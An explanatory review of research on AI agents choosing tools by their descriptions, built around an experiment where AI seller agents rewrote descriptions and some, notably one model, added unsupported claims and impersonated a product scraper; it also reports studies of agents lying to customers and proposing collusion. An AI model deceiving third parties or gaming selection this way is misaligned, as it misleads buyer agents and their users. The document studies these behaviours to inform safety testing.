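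A′(θ)/θ = 1, so A(θ) = θ²/2

The signal costs the seller A(θ)/θ = θ/2, half the benefit. More generally, signaling wastes a fraction β/(β + σ) of the benefit, where β measures how steeply rewards rise with perceived quality and σ measures how quickly the cost of a signal falls with true quality. Raising the cost of signals by the same proportion for all sellers leaves this fraction unchanged, because they send weaker signals.

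Competition increases the waste. When N providers compete for a single prize, with quality spread evenly and σ equal to 1, the waste is (N − 1)/N of the prize. With ten providers that is 90%, the same as in Tullock's contest, though here the spending at least identifies the best tool.

### How language models differ from the buyers in these theories

The rational buyer in these theoretical models knows what sellers want, expects them to exaggerate and draws conclusions from what they leave out. Language models seem less reliable at all three. In Wang's trials, praise that could not be checked moved the choices of two small language models as much as facts did. A buyer that expected every seller to praise itself would probably not respond this way.

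*LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) provides more direct evidence on whether AI agents consider sellers' motives. It simulates markets for credence goods, such as repairs, where the seller knows better than the buyer what the buyer needs. Buyers could infer from the markups on different treatments which one a seller would profit from recommending. The AI consumers ignored this and entered the market whenever prices were low enough, which left them open to exploitation. People often do consider motives. For example, *Under the Influence* (2026) recounts that people find scientific research less credible when they learn it was privately funded.

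Omissions may be even harder for a model to interpret. *AbsenceBench* (2025) tested whether language models can spot what is missing from a document and found that they did poorly, though inserting placeholders at the gaps helped substantially. The suggested reason is that a model's attention mechanism can't attend to text that isn't there. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) found a related weakness in AI judges of clinical notes. Only 6.1% of the omissions they suspected held up when checked, compared with 32.2% of the wrong doses they suspected.

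Neither study involved choosing tools, and an agent that needs a specific capability may notice its absence more easily than a judge looking for any omission. But if agents overlook what a description leaves out, providers lose no calls by staying silent, and unravelling may never start. An entry such as "maximum recipients: not stated" would make the omission explicit in the text the model reads.

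Another difference is that buyers in the theories adjust their reading of claims until it fits how sellers behave, whereas a deployed model may keep choosing tools in the same way for months while providers test new wordings against it. Until developers retrain it or operators change its instructions, providers can keep exploiting any wording that it overrates.

People don't behave exactly as the theories predict. *Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking* (2026) reviews experiments in which human senders revealed more than their incentives would suggest, while some receivers trusted them too much and others too little. AI sellers may also be more honest than the theories assume. If the model that writes a description tends not to invent capabilities, that tendency acts like a penalty for lying, and descriptions can stay informative even though nobody punishes false claims.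 Descriptions did stay informative with four of the five seller models that Tang and colleagues tested.

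## What happened when AI sellers competed over real tools?

In theory, if nothing restrains sellers from claiming whatever they like, their descriptions should end up giving agents no information. Tang and colleagues at Google, Google DeepMind and the University of Toronto tested this in September 2026. They had AI agents write descriptions of real tools whose abilities they had already measured, and had other AI agents choose among the tools using those descriptions.

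### Twenty tools with known abilities

The tools came from the Apify store, a marketplace for programs that collect data from websites. Tang and colleagues searched it for "amazon" and "instagram" and kept public, maintained tools that charged per use, with at most one from each provider. For each platform they took the ten with the most users in the previous 30 days. The ten Amazon tools do quite different jobs. Two collect product pages, three collect search results, two cover bestseller lists, two collect reviews, and one is a database of sellers' contact details. The Instagram tools collect profiles, posts or lists of followers.

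Each question asked for one fact about one product or account, such as a product's bestseller rank or an account's number of followers. The study calls each kind of fact a field. Combining 30 products with 12 fields gave 360 questions about Amazon, and combining 30 accounts with 12 fields gave 360 about Instagram. The products ranged from current bestsellers to items with few reviews.

Before the competition began, the researchers ran every tool on all 30 products or accounts. These 600 runs cost $8.94. They wrote the inputs by hand and switched on every optional output, so that no tool failed because an agent had used it badly. They then used fixed rules to determine which fields each tool had returned.

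On Amazon, the best tool could answer 92% of the questions and the second-best 83%, while four tools could answer none. An agent that picked tools at random would succeed on 28% of the questions, and one that always picked a suitable tool would succeed on 98%. On Instagram, picking at random would succeed on 35% of the questions, and always picking a suitable tool would succeed on 94%. Each platform had four weak tools, which Tang and colleagues define as tools that answer fewer than 10% of the questions.

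### What the buyers and sellers could see

The buyers were two commercial coding agents, Claude Code running Claude Opus 5 and Codex running GPT-5.6 Sol. For each question, a buyer saw the ten descriptions in random order, under code names, and called one tool. The session ended after that call, and the earlier test runs showed whether the tool would have answered. Buyers saw no prices, provider names, input schemas or usage figures, and were told in the prompt that all tools cost the same.

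Each tool had a seller agent, which received the provider's original description, the tool's input schema and one real output record. The agent also saw its rivals' descriptions and selection counts, but not the buyers' questions or the test results. Its instruction was the single sentence about being selected more often.

The experiment covered 20 markets, one for each combination of five seller models (Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Grok 4.6, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Gemini 3.8 Flash), two buyer agents and two platforms. Each market had ten sellers, all using the same model, and one buyer agent that answered all the questions. In round zero, the buyer chose from the providers' own descriptions. The sellers could then rewrite the descriptions before each of the next 19 rounds. Over all 20 rounds, the buyer made 7,200 choices in each market. The researchers ran two of the Amazon markets three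 times to see how much the results varied.

### Counting claims that a tool can't back up

An AI judge read each description and listed which of the 12 fields the seller claimed the tool would return. Vague phrases such as "all product data" didn't count. Tang and colleagues then compared the claimed fields with the record the seller had seen and with the tool's performance in the test runs.

Suppose a description claims price, rating, brand and bestseller rank. The seller's sample record contains price, rating and brand, but in the test runs price and rating were the only fields the tool returned for at least half of the products. Of the four claims, one is unsupported (rank) and two are overclaims (brand and rank). The study measures honesty by unsupported claims, because the seller could check them against its sample record, and accuracy by overclaims, whatever the seller knew.

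A seller could make an unsupported claim in good faith. A single record may lack a field that the tool usually returns, and two tools never produced a usable record, so their sellers saw only an empty record or an error message. But all five models faced the same gaps, so the gaps can't explain large differences between them. The judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, was also one of the seller models. A second judge, Claude Opus 5, agreed with 97% of its decisions on a random sample of Amazon descriptions and 99% for Instagram.

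The study also measures how similar the descriptions are. For each pair, it divides the number of distinct words they share by the number of distinct words that appear in either one, then averages the results over all pairs. A pair scores 0 if the descriptions have no words in common and 1 if they use the same set of words.

For buyers, the study separates two ways of losing a question that some tool could have answered. The buyer may choose a weak tool, or it may choose a capable tool that happens not to return the field in question. Together these losses make up the whole gap between the best possible result and task success:

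best possible − task success = lost to weak tools + lost to capable tools

With the providers' own descriptions on Amazon, the gap was about 10 percentage points. No buyer chose a weak tool, so the whole gap came from buyers who chose capable tools.

### Sixteen markets where buyers lost little

The number of claimed fields grew in all 20 markets. Depending on the model, sellers rewrote their descriptions in 77% to 100% of their turns, and most used nearly all of the 300 characters. At list prices, a seller's turn cost between a fraction of a cent and 13 cents.

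Four of the five models mostly added fields that appeared in the sellers' own records, but their descriptions still became less accurate. On Amazon, overclaims rose from 0.4 per description to between 0.9 and 1.6, and on Instagram from 0.2 to between 0.4 and 1.0. A seller can overclaim without contradicting its record because one record shows little about what the tool covers. A bestseller tool's record may well include a price and a rank, but the tool returns nothing for products that aren't on a bestseller list.

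The table shows task success at the start and averaged over the last five rounds. It gives ranges for the markets that the researchers ran three times.

| Who wrote the descriptions | Amazon, Claude Code buying | Amazon, Codex buying | Instagram, Claude Code buying | Instagram, Codex buying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Providers (round zero) | 87–88% | 89% | 74% | 80% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 92% | 91% | 92% | 78% |
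| GPT-5.6 Sol | 92–94% | 83% | 89% | 92% |
| Grok 4.6 | 94% | 89% | 93% | 90% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 90% | 87% | 75% | 75% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 26–34% | 29% | 40% | 40% |

Task success ended higher than it started in eleven of the sixteen markets without Gemini sellers, and no more than seven points lower in the other five. The largest gains were on Instagram with Claude Code as the buyer, where success rose from 74% to 92% when Claude Opus 5 wrote the descriptions. Descriptions that named specific fields helped the buyer tell one capable tool from another. The weak tools gained almost nothing and were chosen at most 18 times out of 7,200 in any of these markets.

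The provider of the best tool often did worse than the buyers. This table shows the best tool's share of selections, averaged over the two buyer agents.

| Who wrote the descriptions | Amazon | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Providers (round zero) | 63% | 80% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 70% | 75% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 49% | 65% |
| Grok 4.6 | 47% | 43% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 21% | 86% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 11% | 16% |

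With DeepSeek sellers on Amazon, the best tool lost two thirds of its calls, but task success barely changed. This is possible because the second-best tool can answer 83% of the questions by itself, and several others can answer the easy ones. So most of the rewriting in these markets moved income between providers whose tools could do the job, as with the two identical email tools.

The buyers' choices differed widely, which the averages don't show. With GPT-5.6 Sol sellers on Amazon, the best tool ended with 90% of Claude Code's choices and 8% of Codex's. A provider's share of that market could therefore depend heavily on which agent its customers used.

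### Four markets where descriptions stopped helping

By the final round, descriptions written by Gemini 3.8 Flash sellers had an average of 4.7 unsupported claims on Amazon and 3.3 on Instagram, while no other model's average was above 0.8. About half of the claims in a Gemini seller's description were missing from the record the seller had seen. Gemini sellers also rewrote their descriptions least often of the five models, so more frequent editing doesn't explain their higher number of unsupported claims.

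The AI sellers copied the descriptions that buyers chose most. In one Amazon round, six tools' descriptions opened with the same sentence. The average similarity between descriptions rose from about 0.1 to between 0.6 and 0.8.

The buyers then relied on list position, as the models in Wang's experiments did when two descriptions were identical. They chose the first tool in the list for 61% to 79% of the questions, compared with 8% to 25% in the other markets. Since the order was random, always choosing the first tool is the same as choosing at random. This explains why task success on Amazon ended at about 30%, close to the 28% expected from random choice.

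With Codex as the buyer, success on Amazon fell from 89% to 29%, or from about 320 of the 360 questions in each round to about 104. For about 353 of them, at least one tool on the list could have answered correctly. On Instagram, success fell from an average of 77% to 40%, or about 133 fewer questions per round. Weak tools, which no buyer had chosen at the start, received between a quarter and two fifths of the questions by the end.

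Tang and colleagues found that success first dropped below 85% of its starting value in round 2 on Amazon but not until round 11 on Instagram, both with Codex as the buyer. In all four markets, within the first three rewrites, unsupported claims rose above the highest level seen with any other seller model, and this never happened later than the drop in success. A store could therefore use a rise in unsupported claims as an early warning, although four markets with one seller model are too few to determine what level should trigger the warning.

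Task success in these markets also remained unstable from round to round. Over the last ten rounds, its standard deviation was between about 6 and 13 points, compared with at most 4.3 in the other markets.

### A contact database that posed as a product scraper

The database of sellers' contact details could not answer any of the 360 Amazon questions. The table tracks the database's description in a market with Gemini sellers and Claude Code as the buyer.

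| Round | What the description offered | Times chosen |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Contact details of Amazon sellers | 0 |
| 2 | Seller details, with some product terms added | 0 |
| 4 | Product and seller data | 10 |
| 6 | Product data | 17 |
| 8 | Seller details again | 0 |
| 12 | Product data | 40 |
| 19 | Product data | 35 |

From round 4 on, the seller copied the opening sentence and list of fields from the tools that actually collected product data. Buyers chose its tool up to 53 times in a round, and all of those calls would have failed. The seller returned to an accurate description in rounds 8 and 14, and both times it lost all its calls until it copied the product tools again. It had no memory of earlier rounds, so it could not have known that an accurate description had lost it calls before.

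When the other four models sold the same database to Claude Code, they were still describing it as a source of seller contacts at the end of the 19 rounds, and it received no calls. Claude Opus 5's final description began with "SELLERS/SUPPLIERS, not products". Like the Gemini seller, these sellers could see which rivals were winning and could have copied them.

This example probably overstates how much a tool gains from impersonation in a real store. Every question was about products, so an honest description of the database could never get it called. But some users want to contact Amazon sellers, and a clear description would help their agents find the database.

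### Changing the instruction

Tang and colleagues also tested whether the results depended on the wording of the sellers' objective. They reran the Amazon market for ten rounds with Claude Code as the buyer and either Gemini or GPT-5.6 Sol sellers. In one version they added a sentence telling sellers to describe only what their tool returned. In another they told sellers that their revenue depended entirely on how often buyers selected their tool. The table gives averages over rounds 5 to 9.

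| Seller model | Instruction | Task success | Lost to weak tools | Unsupported claims per description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Original | 41% | 22.7% | 3.9 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Honesty sentence | 94% | 0.1% | 0.8 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Revenue pressure | 30% | 43.3% | 5.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Original | 92% | 0.0% | 0.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Honesty sentence | 93% | 0.0% | 0.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Revenue pressure | 92% | 0.0% | 0.5 |

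The honesty sentence nearly eliminated the damage, and buyers did better than they had with the providers' own descriptions. Gemini sellers could therefore read their evidence and describe their tools fairly accurately, but did not do so by default. The effect of revenue pressure is less certain, because the researchers ran each new instruction only once per model, and success in the original Gemini markets varied enough that a fall from 41% to 30% could be partly chance.

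A provider writes its own seller's instructions and may prefer to leave out the sentence telling it to be honest. That sentence may also not work in other settings. Tang and colleagues note that sellers in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026), a study of simulated merchants, invented product attributes even when told to be honest.

Providers could also train a model to sell. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small models on the sales pitches that simulated customers preferred. Their summary reports a 6.3% increase in sales alongside a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. With the method behind the 14% figure, the trained Llama model won about 56% of contests against its untrained version, and the share of its pitches that misrepresented the product rose from 2.28% to 2.60%. That small rise is uncertain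 because two of the three checks showed no change. With a second set of simulated customers, the increase was clearer, from 2.44% to 3.58%.

Human readers also preferred the trained model's pitches, in 520 of 925 comparisons, so what it learned from simulated customers worked on people too. But training affected honesty far less in that study than the choice of seller model did in the tool markets, where no seller received special training. The pitch study counted misleading pitches, while the tool-market study counted false claims within each description, but the gap is probably too wide for this difference to explain fully.

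### Honesty toward people the seller never meets

The Gemini sellers did what their providers asked and gave them no false information. But they harmed the buyer agents and those agents' users, with whom they never interacted. Tang and colleagues argue that honesty toward such third parties should be part of safety alignment, the work of making AI systems behave safely and as people intend. Most honesty tests check whether a model tells the truth to the person it is talking to, so a model could pass them and still write false descriptions for third parties.

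Tang and colleagues base their argument on the comparison between seller models. All the sellers had the same incentive and the same kind of information, and nothing in the market punished false claims. In the sixteen milder markets, only the sellers' own restraint protected buyers. Tang and colleagues therefore propose testing models as sellers before anyone deploys them in that role. The tester would give a model accurate information about a product and a reason to exaggerate, leave honesty out of the instructions, and count the claims that the information contradicts.

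A separate test is worthwhile only if existing tests miss the problem. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) offer a comparison from customer service in *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives*. Their models first had to show that they knew what a customer was owed, such as a refund. The models then talked to the customer under a private business objective that favoured refusing, but they were not told to lie. The rate of lying ranged from 0% to about 54% across 18 models.

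Gemini 3.5 Flash lied in 36% to 39% of these cases, which fits its successor's behaviour as a seller. DeepSeek V4 Pro lied in 52% to 54% and Grok 4.3 in 22% to 26%, but the DeepSeek and Grok sellers in the tool markets mostly kept to their evidence. The model versions differ, so this is only weak evidence that a model's honesty with its own customers is a poor predictor of how it will behave as a seller.

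It is less clear whether the Gemini sellers knowingly lied. They may have copied a winning list of fields without checking it against their own record. Li, Acquisti and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*, had the same difficulty with AI agents that managed competing vending machines for a simulated year. They classed 12.6% of 2,583 emails between rivals as misaligned, meaning they contained false claims, manipulation, threats or proposals to collude. About 65% of those were false factual claims, although the agents' instructions mentioned neither honesty nor deception.

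The main AI judge found no confirmed intent to deceive in any of the 131 false-claim emails that came with a summary of the sender's reasoning, while two other judges found a handful of cases. Such summaries can leave out a motive, so the true number may be higher. Carelessness was common. Agents had checked at least one of their claims immediately beforehand in only about a fifth of the emails where a tool could have done so. A false description misleads a buyer agent whether it is a lie or an oversight, but the remedy may differ. A reminder may be enough for a seller that doesn't check its claims, while one that lies deliberately may ignore it.

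### What a real store would change

Buyers in the study had much less information than they might have in practice. Apify's home page, *53,859 tools for your AI*, shows tools with user numbers and star ratings, and the store profile of one developer, Zinin, also gives the share of runs that succeeded. Tang and colleagues hid such information so that any change in the buyers' choices would come from the descriptions. They also hid the input schemas, which agents normally see under MCP. A buyer might have avoided the contact database after seeing that its schema accepts a product category and a seller's country, but no product number.

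Buyers also couldn't switch to another tool after a failure. Suppose three of ten tools can answer a question and the descriptions are useless. A random first choice succeeds 30% of the time. If the agent notices a failure and tries another tool at random, its chance of success rises to 1 − (7/10 × 6/9), or 53%. Switching would recover many of the lost answers but require extra calls. An agent with memory could also learn to avoid the contact database after one bad experience.

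Ratings and memory don't necessarily stop sellers from exaggerating, though. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) simulated a market where buyers and sellers were GPT-4o agents with memory, and buyers rated sellers after each purchase. Each advertised quality had a fixed price. A seller earned $4 by honestly selling a good product and $6 by passing off a poor one as good. With ratings alone, sellers misrepresented their goods in an average of 46 out of 357 sales per run (13%). When sellers could also stake money they would lose if a buyer proved a claim false, the average was 14 out of 462 (3%). Each average comes from five runs that varied a lot, and GPT-4o is an old model, but the results suggest that ratings alone would not have made the Gemini sellers honest.

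The results could also look better than they would in practice because each market contained sellers from only one model, whereas a real store would mix them. The more honest sellers never lost calls to a rival model's false claims, so the study can't show whether their restraint would last if they did. In the vending-machine simulation, the odds that an email was misaligned were 1.65 times as high if the recipient had recently sent the writer a misaligned one. Li and colleagues caution that this is a correlation, but if bad conduct does spread this way, one group of exaggerating sellers might influence the rest.

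The 300-character limit also matters, but the direction of its effect is unclear. A longer description would give a capable tool room for details that help a buyer, but would also give its rivals more to copy.

The results also apply only to the model versions tested. Each seller model ran inside its own company's agent software, so the software may explain some of the differences between models. Tang and colleagues warn against using the findings to judge any company. The vending-machine study supports that caution, because its rate of misaligned emails varied more than four times as much between versions from the same company as between the averages of different companies.

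Updating a buyer agent's model can also reshuffle the market shares of competing products, according to *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), a study of AI shopping agents. The tool markets had only two buyer agents, and they disagreed widely, so the selection shares are much less likely to hold elsewhere than the finding that sellers exaggerate.

The sellers could not change the tools themselves. A real provider that lost two thirds of its calls, as the best Amazon tool did with DeepSeek sellers, could improve its tool, spend less on it or withdraw it from the store. Those decisions would affect users long after the descriptions had changed again.

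## Does the competition lead to better or worse tools being built?

Whether a provider improves its tool depends partly on whether doing so wins as many calls as improving the tool's description. Rewriting a description can be useful even when the tool stays the same, because many descriptions leave out information agents need.

### What better descriptions can do

Hasan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Tool Descriptions Are Smelly!*, examined 856 tools from 103 MCP servers. Three language models rated each description from 1 to 5 on its statement of purpose, usage guidelines, limitations, explanation of inputs, examples and completeness. A description counted as defective if its average rating on any of these was below 3, and 97.1% were defective. That standard is demanding, since it calls for examples and at least three or four sentences. But 56% of the descriptions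 didn't make the tool's purpose clear, and 89.8% didn't adequately state its limitations. PayPal's description of its invoicing tool, for instance, reads in full "Creates PayPal Invoice Link." Descriptions on companies' own servers were no better than those on volunteers' servers.

Hasan and colleagues then used GPT-4.1-mini to write fuller descriptions for the tools in MCP-Universe, a benchmark of 231 tasks such as financial analysis and route planning. They ran the tools first so the new descriptions could include real examples and observed limitations. The table shows how agents performed with the original and fuller descriptions.

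| Model | Success, original | Success, fuller | Steps per task, original | Steps per task, fuller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 18.2% | 29.4% | 5.2 | 8.1 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 19.9% | 26.0% | 7.8 | 14.1 |
| GLM-4.5 | 24.7% | 25.3% | 7.3 | 14.8 |
| Qwen3-Next | 15.6% | 21.2% | 9.5 | 7.0 |

Success rose by a median of 5.85 percentage points and the number of steps by a median of 67%, so operators pay for more tokens. Across the 24 combinations of model and task type (the benchmark has six types), success rose in 13 and fell in four (16.7%). The largest fall was 9 points, for GLM-4.5 on web searches.

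The comparison is weaker for the first three models, because their original scores come from an earlier study that also used a different web search server. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) cites a finding that scores on tool-calling benchmarks can differ by 18.9 points between repeated runs of the same set-up. Hasan and colleagues ran both halves of the test themselves only for Qwen3-Next. Its score rose by a statistically significant 5.6 points, and it needed fewer steps. Because its context window was small, it was given shorter descriptions than the other models, without examples or explanations of inputs. The evidence that informative text helps is therefore stronger than the evidence that it makes agents take more steps.

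Longer descriptions sometimes made agents less successful. On financial tasks, GPT-4.1 succeeded 67.5% of the time when descriptions contained only the purpose and guidelines, and 57.5% of the time when it had the full description. One useful guideline for a share-price tool was to set the end date a day late, because the tool returns the previous day's closing price. The same tool's list of limitations included a vague remark about a contradiction, which may have confused the model.

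When every provider adds praise, the gains cancel out. Here, by contrast, every description improved at once and agents completed more tasks, so users could gain without any provider losing. However, a neutral team wrote these descriptions after testing the tools. A provider competing for calls has good reason to explain how to set the dates, but less reason to list what its tool can't do.

### Do informative descriptions win calls?

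Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Docs to Descriptions*, tested whether a provider gains from documenting its tool well. They assembled ten groups of five real servers, with each group doing the same job, such as managing calendars or files. In each group they rewrote one server's description to be accurate, clear, complete and concise, and left the other four unchanged. GPT-4o-mini chose a server for each of 100 requests per group. It chose the rewritten one 72% of the time on average, from 65% for location services to 81% for file systems.

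Under the proportional selection rule, a 72% share among five tools means that the rewritten description had about ten times the weight of each rival's. *Advertising to Agents* estimates a similar weight for stacked praise with GPT-5.4-mini, although the models and lists differ. A provider may therefore win about as many calls by documenting its tool as by praising it.

The true gain is uncertain because Wang and colleagues compared the 72% with an even share of 20% and did not measure how often the model chose each server before the rewrite. Those shares may have been uneven, since the *BiasBusters* experiments showed that models often have strong favourites among similar tools. The test also used one small, old model and recorded which server it chose, but not whether the task succeeded.

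An agent can't see a server's code, so it can't check the server's description against it. In a separate test, descriptions written to be accurate won 15.9% of choices and inaccurate ones won 7.1%. The accurate descriptions were probably chosen more often because they were more specific or made more sense. A false description with equally specific details might have done just as well.

Most providers did not seem to have exploited this by March 2025, when Wang and colleagues collected 10,831 servers. A language model compared the servers' descriptions with their code and found 572 cases where the description included behaviour that the code lacked, 931 where it left out something the code did, and 3,449 where it gave the wrong meaning for an input. Wang and colleagues attribute such defects to developers who write the code first and treat the description as an afterthought. More competition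 could make those developers take more care, as in the tool markets where richer descriptions helped buyers.

### Dividing effort between the tool and its text

In the longer run, effort that goes into the text may come at the expense of the tool. Suppose a provider divides a fixed budget between the tool's quality, q, and its text, m, and expects to earn

a√q + b√m

The square roots mean that each extra dollar earns less than the one before. The weights a and b measure how strongly the provider's income responds to quality and to text. At the best split, the last dollar earns the same on either:

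a / (2√q) = b / (2√m)

Hence m/q = b²/a², and the share of the budget that goes to quality is a²/(a² + b²). The provider spends half its budget on quality if the two weights are equal, but only 10% if the text weight is three times the quality weight.

The result changes if the provider can spend as much as it likes and keep whatever it doesn't spend. It then invests in quality until the last dollar earns back one dollar, which happens at q = a²/4. This amount doesn't depend on the text weight, so a larger reward for text doesn't reduce spending on quality. A developer with a few free hours a week is closer to the fixed-budget case, and a company that can hire more engineers is closer to this one.

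Cheap AI writing also weakens the conflict, because it leaves the provider nearly all its budget for the tool. But the provider will invest that money in quality only if a better tool earns it more, and when nobody can tell a good tool from a bad one, it doesn't (a is zero). The lack of reward for engineering may therefore threaten quality more than spending on text does.

### When a score can reward real improvement

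Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, work out when a score can encourage real improvement even though people can game it. Their main example is a student who can study, cheat on a test or copy homework, and whose teacher sees only the test and homework marks. Studying can be the best choice even if cheating raises the test mark faster and copying raises the homework mark faster, because studying raises both.

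The same could happen with tools. Suppose a score combines users' ratings with the number of users who keep a tool installed. An hour of engineering raises both measures by 2 points. An hour spent on fake reviews raises ratings by 3, and an hour spent on fake installations raises the installation measure by 3. If the two measures count equally, engineering adds 4 points to the total and either kind of fakery adds 3, so the provider improves its tool. If ratings count three times as much as installations, engineering adds 8 points and fake reviews add 9, so the provider fakes reviews.

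A provider would need 40 minutes of fake reviews and 40 minutes of fake installations to raise both measures as much as an hour of engineering does. Because faking takes 80 minutes in total, some set of weights on the measures makes engineering worthwhile. If faking raised each measure by 5 points an hour, it would take only 48 minutes in total. The provider could then get the same score in less time, so no rule that rewards higher measures could make improving the tool worthwhile. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that this test works in general, and that if any such rule can make the desired effort worthwhile, a weighted sum of the measures can too.

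An agent that chooses tools by their descriptions can judge them only by the text. A provider may need a week to add a function that justifies one new sentence, but can write a false sentence in a minute. Rewarding attractive text therefore cannot make engineering the better use of that week, however the rewards are designed.

Kleinberg and Raghavan consider one person with a fixed amount of effort, no rivals and complete knowledge of how the score works. Their negative result should still hold under competition, because a provider that gets the same text for less work is better off whatever its rivals do. The other assumptions are less likely to hold. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) allows for more general costs and for people who don't fully understand the rule, which surely includes most tool providers. A provider may also improve its tool for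 other reasons, for example because it uses the tool itself.

Cut-offs can make gaming more tempting. *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025) compares manipulation, which takes little effort but may fail, with improvement, which takes more effort but always works. People just below the threshold for success choose manipulation because they need only a little luck. If improvement takes enough effort, everyone who acts at all chooses manipulation. Providers whose tools narrowly miss an agent's shortlist may therefore be the most tempted to exaggerate.

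Real improvements have an advantage if they last longer than gaming. *On classification of strategic agents who can both game and improve* (2022) describes a model by Harris and colleagues in which improvements carry over to later rounds but gaming has to start again each time. Evaluators can then encourage a wider range of good behaviour. A tool's flattering description, however, stays online until somebody changes it. It may still lose its effect when developers update the models that read it, so frequent updates could favour providers that invest in the tool itself.

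### What happens when users can refuse

Exaggeration and quality sometimes increase together. *Clickbait vs. Quality* (Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier, 2024) studies creators who compete for a platform's recommendation. Quality and tricks such as sensational headlines both increase engagement, but tricks take less effort and annoy users. The platform recommends the most engaging item that users are still willing to consume.

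In a simple version of the model, a user's satisfaction is 1 + q − g, where q is quality and g is the amount of gaming. Engagement is q + g, and the user refuses anything with satisfaction below zero. A creator who wants to game more therefore has to raise quality to keep the user. Immorlica and colleagues prove that quality and gaming rise together in equilibrium when users are alike and gaming has a cost.

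They also prove that making gaming more expensive can lower the quality that users consume. Suppose winning the recommendation is worth 1 to a creator, quality costs 1 per unit, and users tolerate at most 1 + q units of gaming when quality is q. If gaming is free, the creator can afford quality of up to 1. If gaming costs 0.5 per unit, a creator that games as much as users tolerate can afford quality of at most ⅓, because it has to pay for both.

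Creators add tricks until user satisfaction falls to zero, so more quality doesn't leave users better off here. If the platform recommended items at random, creators would have no reason to add quality or tricks, and users would get a satisfaction of 1. In this model, random recommendation is always better when users are alike and would enjoy content that took no effort to make, but the result can reverse when users differ.

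Immorlica and colleagues looked for the same pattern in a survey of 1,730 Twitter users. They treated anger in a tweet as a sign of heavier gaming and favourites as a sign of quality. Angrier tweets had slightly more favourites, but the correlation was only 0.13 in the feeds Twitter had selected for engagement. Anger itself may also attract favourites, so this is weak support for the theory.

The main obstacle to applying the model to tools is that its users can judge an item before they consume it. Creators provide quality only because users might otherwise refuse the item. An agent usually learns whether a tool works only by calling it, and by then the provider has already received the call. If agents called tools regardless of quality, providers in this model would rely only on gaming, because it is cheaper than quality.

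### Do users come back after a failure?

A bad experience can still discipline providers if it affects the next choice. Suppose an agent keeps using a tool until it fails, then chooses afresh from the descriptions. If tool i fulfils a share pᵢ of requests and its description has weight f(dᵢ), its long-run share of calls is proportional to

f(dᵢ) / (1 − pᵢ)

An agent makes an average of 10 calls to a tool that fulfils 90% of requests before leaving it, and 1.1 calls to one that fulfils 10%. The table shows the good tool's share of calls when these two compete.

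| Descriptions | Agent forgets every failure | Agent keeps a tool until it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Equally attractive | 50% | 90% |
| The weak tool's has ten times the weight | 9% | 47% |

Once the agent has memory, cutting a tool's failure rate from 10% to 5% helps its provider as much as doubling the weight of the tool's description. Even so, a weak tool with a flattering enough description can get about half the calls, because the description attracts the agent again each time it makes a fresh choice.

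The middle column covers agents that start every task in a new session, as the buyers in Tang, Bai and colleagues' experiment did. These agents can't remember a tool's past failures, but a developer who connects a server to an agent can, and can disconnect the server after repeated failures. This works best when failures are obvious, as when a newsletter never goes out. It works less well when a tool returns a plausible but wrong price, or when an agent tries a second tool and finishes the task without reporting the first one's failure.

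### Which providers gain most from being chosen?

Competition through text could favour good tools if their providers were willing to spend more on it than other providers. Berman and Katona (2013) study the equivalent question for websites in *The Role of Search Engine Optimization in Search Marketing* and find that, without paid links, search engine optimisation improves rankings if and only if a site's quality is sufficiently correlated with how much its owner values visitors. With paid links, optimisation can improve the results whatever the correlation.

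Tullock's contest shows how competition between tools might work. With two providers, each one's equilibrium share of calls is proportional to the value it places on a call. If a call is worth $2 to the provider of a good tool and $1 to the provider of a weak one, the good tool gets two thirds of the calls. If the values are swapped, the good tool gets one third.

Which case is more realistic depends on how providers earn money. If all tools charge the same fee per call and good ones cost more to run, the weak tool's provider makes more on each call and will spend more to win it. If satisfied users come back or buy the provider's other products, a call is worth more to the good tool's provider. This is probably true of a company that offers an email tool to attract subscribers to its email service.

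However, cheap AI writing removes much of the potential benefit. If a better and a worse provider can both buy the most attractive description for a dollar, the better one gains no advantage from being willing to pay $100.

### Will providers specialise or copy each other?

Providers can also compete by building different tools. *Supply-Side Equilibria in Recommender Systems* (Jagadeesan, Garg and Steinhardt, 2022) analyses when producers specialise. In its model, products have several features, users value them differently, and the platform shows each user the product that suits them best. Each producer pays a one-time cost of sᵝ to create its product, where s is the product's overall strength.

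Suppose one user wants only scheduling and another wants only attachments. If overall strength is the square root of the sum of the squared features, a tool that is equally good at both has √2 times the strength of a specialist that matches it on one, and so costs 2^(β/2) times as much. At β = 2, it costs twice as much and can serve twice as many users. At β = 4, it costs four times as much, which makes specialising more attractive. Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that in this example producers can all settle on the same mix of features only if β is at most 2.

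When all producers make the same kind of product, competition drives their profits to zero. Specialising reduces competition and can let them make a profit. A profitable tool provider would have more money for maintenance and more to lose by disappointing its users.

The platform in this model knows how well each product suits each user, and producers can't fake a feature. An agent that relies on descriptions may not notice a specialist's advantage if a general tool's description claims the same function. In the tool markets with Gemini sellers, a database of contact details won calls because its seller described it as a product scraper. Specialising is also profitable only if serving everyone is disproportionately expensive, which will vary among tools. For example, combining a calendar with a payment service may cost much more than adding a second data field to a scraper.

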